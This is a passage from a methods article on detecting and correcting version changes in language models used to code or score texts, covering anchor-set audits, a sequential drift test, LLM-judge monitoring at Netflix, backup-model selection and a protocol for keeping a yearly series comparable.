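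Anchors can also reveal an unannounced change. Sunkavalli used a paired t-test to compare the scores that both versions gave the same 20 essays, and it caught four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Tracking kappa was less efficient. It caught the largest shift 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it did not show the direction or size of the change.

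A yes/no code carries much less information than a score out of 1,000, so these sample sizes are too small for most content analysis. In the distrust example, the old and new coders would disagree on about three of 20 articles, which is too few for any test. The researchers would need about 350 articles to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point gap.

### Withhold, rescore or calibrate

Before trusting a new version, researchers should find out what kind of change it brings. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on anchors that include texts of known quality. It asks three questions, in this order:

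1. Has the scale collapsed? If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the version barely separates sound from flawed texts, don't use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions rank the texts less alike than either version does when rerun, rescore the old texts with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Has only the level moved? If the versions put more than 10% of texts on different sides of the cut-off, calibrate the new version on the anchors.

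The audit's thresholds were set after some of the data had been seen, so the fairest test came from two later upgrades. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration but greatly understated the problem. The two versions disagreed about acceptance on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of the larger set of proposals, and calibration reduced the 33% only to 19%. The audit also recommended calibration for DeepSeek's move from a smaller to a larger model, but nobody checked that advice on a larger set.

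The second question may be too strict for a project that needs only a yearly share. All three open-weight upgrades changed the ranking more than reruns did, including Qwen's, whose average was easy to correct. A trend depends more on whether the shift differs between kinds of text that might become more or less common, such as broadsheet and tabloid articles.

The audit is easy to adapt to categories. Researchers can check whether the new coder still separates clear cases from clear non-cases, then compare the change in the share of yes codes across newspapers, topics and years. About 24 anchors were enough for Zhang and Yang's scores when the model was working properly, but a yes/no code would need far more.

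### Did the coder change, or the world?

A project that codes texts every day can't run a full audit each time, but it needs to know quickly whether a sudden fall in the series comes from the texts or the coder. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test designed for companies that use one language model to judge the output of another. It uses a fixed set of anchors that people have scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one anchor, drawn at random. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge, not in the incoming texts, can affect these scores.

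With scores between 0 and 1, Li calculates for each rescored anchor

gap = (model score − human score + 1) / 2.

The baseline is the average gap of the original judge over all the anchors. The test then works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the gaps have fallen below the baseline. Each new anchor multiplies the money by

1 + bet × (baseline − gap).

A second gambler bets that the gaps have risen, using the same formula with the sign reversed. The size of each bet may depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so neither gambler can expect to gain money. The probability that a gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. With one scale and two gamblers, raising an alarm when either reaches 20 units therefore gives at most a 10% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. For several scales,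 the threshold is twice the number of scales divided by the tolerated false-alarm rate.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring 0.2 lower, so each gap is 0.4. With a bet of 1, the money grows by 10% per anchor and passes 20 after 32 anchors.

Another test of the same type monitors the incoming texts. If only that test raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the system that produced the texts. If the test on the anchors raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test, the rule attributes the change to the judge. It does so even when the system has changed too, so researchers have to repair the judge before they can draw conclusions about the world.

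Li ran the method on ratings of chatbot answers and ratings of summaries, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each type of rating, with a change after item 300. For every five items, the judge rescored one anchor from a set of 200.

| Situation | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaces 3.1 Pro: change of judge detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter scoring prompt: judge correctly blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
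| No change: false alarms by Li's test | 3% | 3% |
| No change: false alarms by repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The replacement judge raised scores by at most 0.07, and the anchor test typically needed about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors, to detect the change. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, it detected the change only 7% of the time. The test on the incoming texts checks only for falling scores, so this more lenient judge could not have triggered a false alarm about the system. The stricter prompt was the harder test of whether the method could tell a change in the judge from a change in the system.

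The last row concerns what Li calls the industry default, an ordinary z-test at the 5% level rerun after every new anchor. Each run adds to the chance of a false alarm. Even one independent test a month would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

The test's logic also applies to categories, because it requires only that the codes lie within fixed limits, but yes/no codes would probably need more anchors to reach the same detection rates. A project that codes one batch a year has little use for a sequential test and can compare the anchors once before coding each new batch.

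*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix has people check models that pass or fail short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title. Each week at least three people label about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on new titles. The majority label is the standard, and an alert goes off if the model scores more than two standard deviations below the average person on any measure. No alert occurred during the five-week experiment, so the procedure for responding to one has not been tested in live use.

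Passing or failing a text under written rules is close to content coding, and weekly human labels show whether the model works on new material. But the alert is based on agreement, so a model could become steadily more lenient while agreement stays within the permitted range. Netflix also adds the new labels to its benchmark and revises its guidelines when reviewers find recurring problems. This suits a company that wants the best current judgments, but each revision would break a time series.

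### Choosing a replacement in advance

A team that depends on a hosted model can pick its successor before the provider forces a change. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, propose testing open-weight models as backups on a validation sample of 100 to 200 texts. Every model codes the same texts, and a logistic regression predicts whether each code matches the human one:

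log-odds of a match = constant + effect of the model.

Cheng and colleagues use a regression that treats the hosted model as the baseline and accounts for all the models coding the same texts. They accept an open-weight model as a backup if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. In each of the five tasks they plot, a hosted model did best and at least one open-weight model passed this test.

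This result is weaker than it sounds because a small sample can hide large differences. In one of the five tasks, classifying the intent behind statements in customer-service dialogues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.427 and the best of three open-weight models had 0.251. A backup still passed a test that counts exact matches. The regression also ignores the direction of the errors. With 200 texts, the new coder in the distrust example would nearly always pass as a substitute for the old one, since their accuracies are 90% and 92%. The series would then jump by six points.

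The method is more useful for measuring a trend if researchers predict whether each model codes a text "yes", instead of whether its code matches, and apply an equivalence test to the difference in the share of "yes" codes.

### How anchors go bad

If researchers publish their anchor texts with the human codes, the next model may train on them. It will then code the anchors better than new articles, and the link between the old and new coders will be wrong. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen recognised 29% of their proposals by title, compared with 12% for the older one. The gap between versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on recognised proposals, but those were older and better rated, which may explain part of the difference. Sunkavalli tested for memorised essays by giving each model the first 150 words and checking how closely its continuation matched the original. None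 of the 22 tests detected memorisation, but the method can find only word-for-word memory. The safest course is to keep the anchors and their codes private and to compare the two coders on some recent texts as well.

Anchor sets also become outdated. A set from 2024 contains none of the slogans of 2028, so a coder can reproduce all the old codes and still miss new forms of distrust. Li notes that the meaning of the category may also shift, and then a disagreement with the old human codes no longer shows that the model changed. Adding new texts every year helps, but the person who codes them may be stricter than the original coders. Mixing some unmarked old anchors into the new batch shows whether this is so, as it does with test scorers.

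The third danger is a set that doesn't resemble the series. Sunkavalli found that a model's severity relative to people differed by up to 0.84 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays, so a correction from one collection can be badly wrong for another. Leaving out difficult texts is just as risky. In the mortality study, the software rejected about 20% of death certificates, and staff had coded only a few of those by hand when the first ratios came out. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias unlikely but withheld the ratios for causes that the sample clearly covered badly. Researchers should be equally careful about dropping articles on which a model returns a malformed answer.

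### A protocol for a yearly series

Suppose the distrust project codes 1,000 articles a year and has to replace its coder after the fifth year. The work of keeping the series comparable begins in the first year.

1. Store the text of every article exactly as the model received it, with its date, newspaper and probability of selection. Store the full prompt, model version, settings, software and every raw answer, and the model file itself if the model is open-weight.
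2. Draw 500 further articles at random as anchors. Have two people code them independently, and keep them private. Add about 100 each year from the new material, with 50 old ones mixed in to check the people.
3. Before coding each new year, recode the anchors and compare the yes share with both the previous run and the first. If two versions disagree as often as the old and new coders do, 500 anchors will reveal a five-point shift about four times in five.
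4. Have people code a random 200 of each year's articles, or more if the project needs a more precise trend.
5. When the provider announces a shutdown, freeze the codebook and choose the successor. Run both coders on all the stored articles, or at least on the whole of the latest year, and run each of them twice to measure the noise.
6. Check for collapse, then for shifts that differ between newspapers, topics or years, and only then for a general shift. Reject a coder that has collapsed.
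7. Publish the new coder's codes for every year whose texts survive. Use a link only for years whose texts are gone, and only if the shift is similar across groups. Mark the break and keep the old series available.

Suppose the texts from the first four years are gone, so the researchers can double-code only articles from the fifth. The change from the fifth year to the sixth needs no link, because the new coder has coded both. The change from the first year to the sixth does, and the uncertainty of the link adds to its variance:

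variance of the change = sampling variance of year 1 + sampling variance of year 6 + variance of the link.

For each double-coded article, the new code minus the old one is −1, 0 or 1. In the example, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so the standard error of the link is about 0.40 divided by the square root of the number of double-coded articles.

| Articles double-coded | Standard error of the link | 95% interval for the change since year 1 |
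|---|---|---|
| None needed (same coder) | 0 | ±3.7 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | ±6.7 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ±5.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ±4.1 points |

Double-coding the 1,000 articles of the fifth year recovers most of the lost precision, and a second thousand adds little. Coding more articles in the other years can't make up for a small overlap. With 10,000 articles a year and 200 in the overlap, the interval would still be ±5.7 points. If the early texts are gone, every further change of coder adds another link. After three changes with 1,000 double-coded articles each, the interval would also be ±5.7 points, so such a project has good reason to keep each coder as long as it can.
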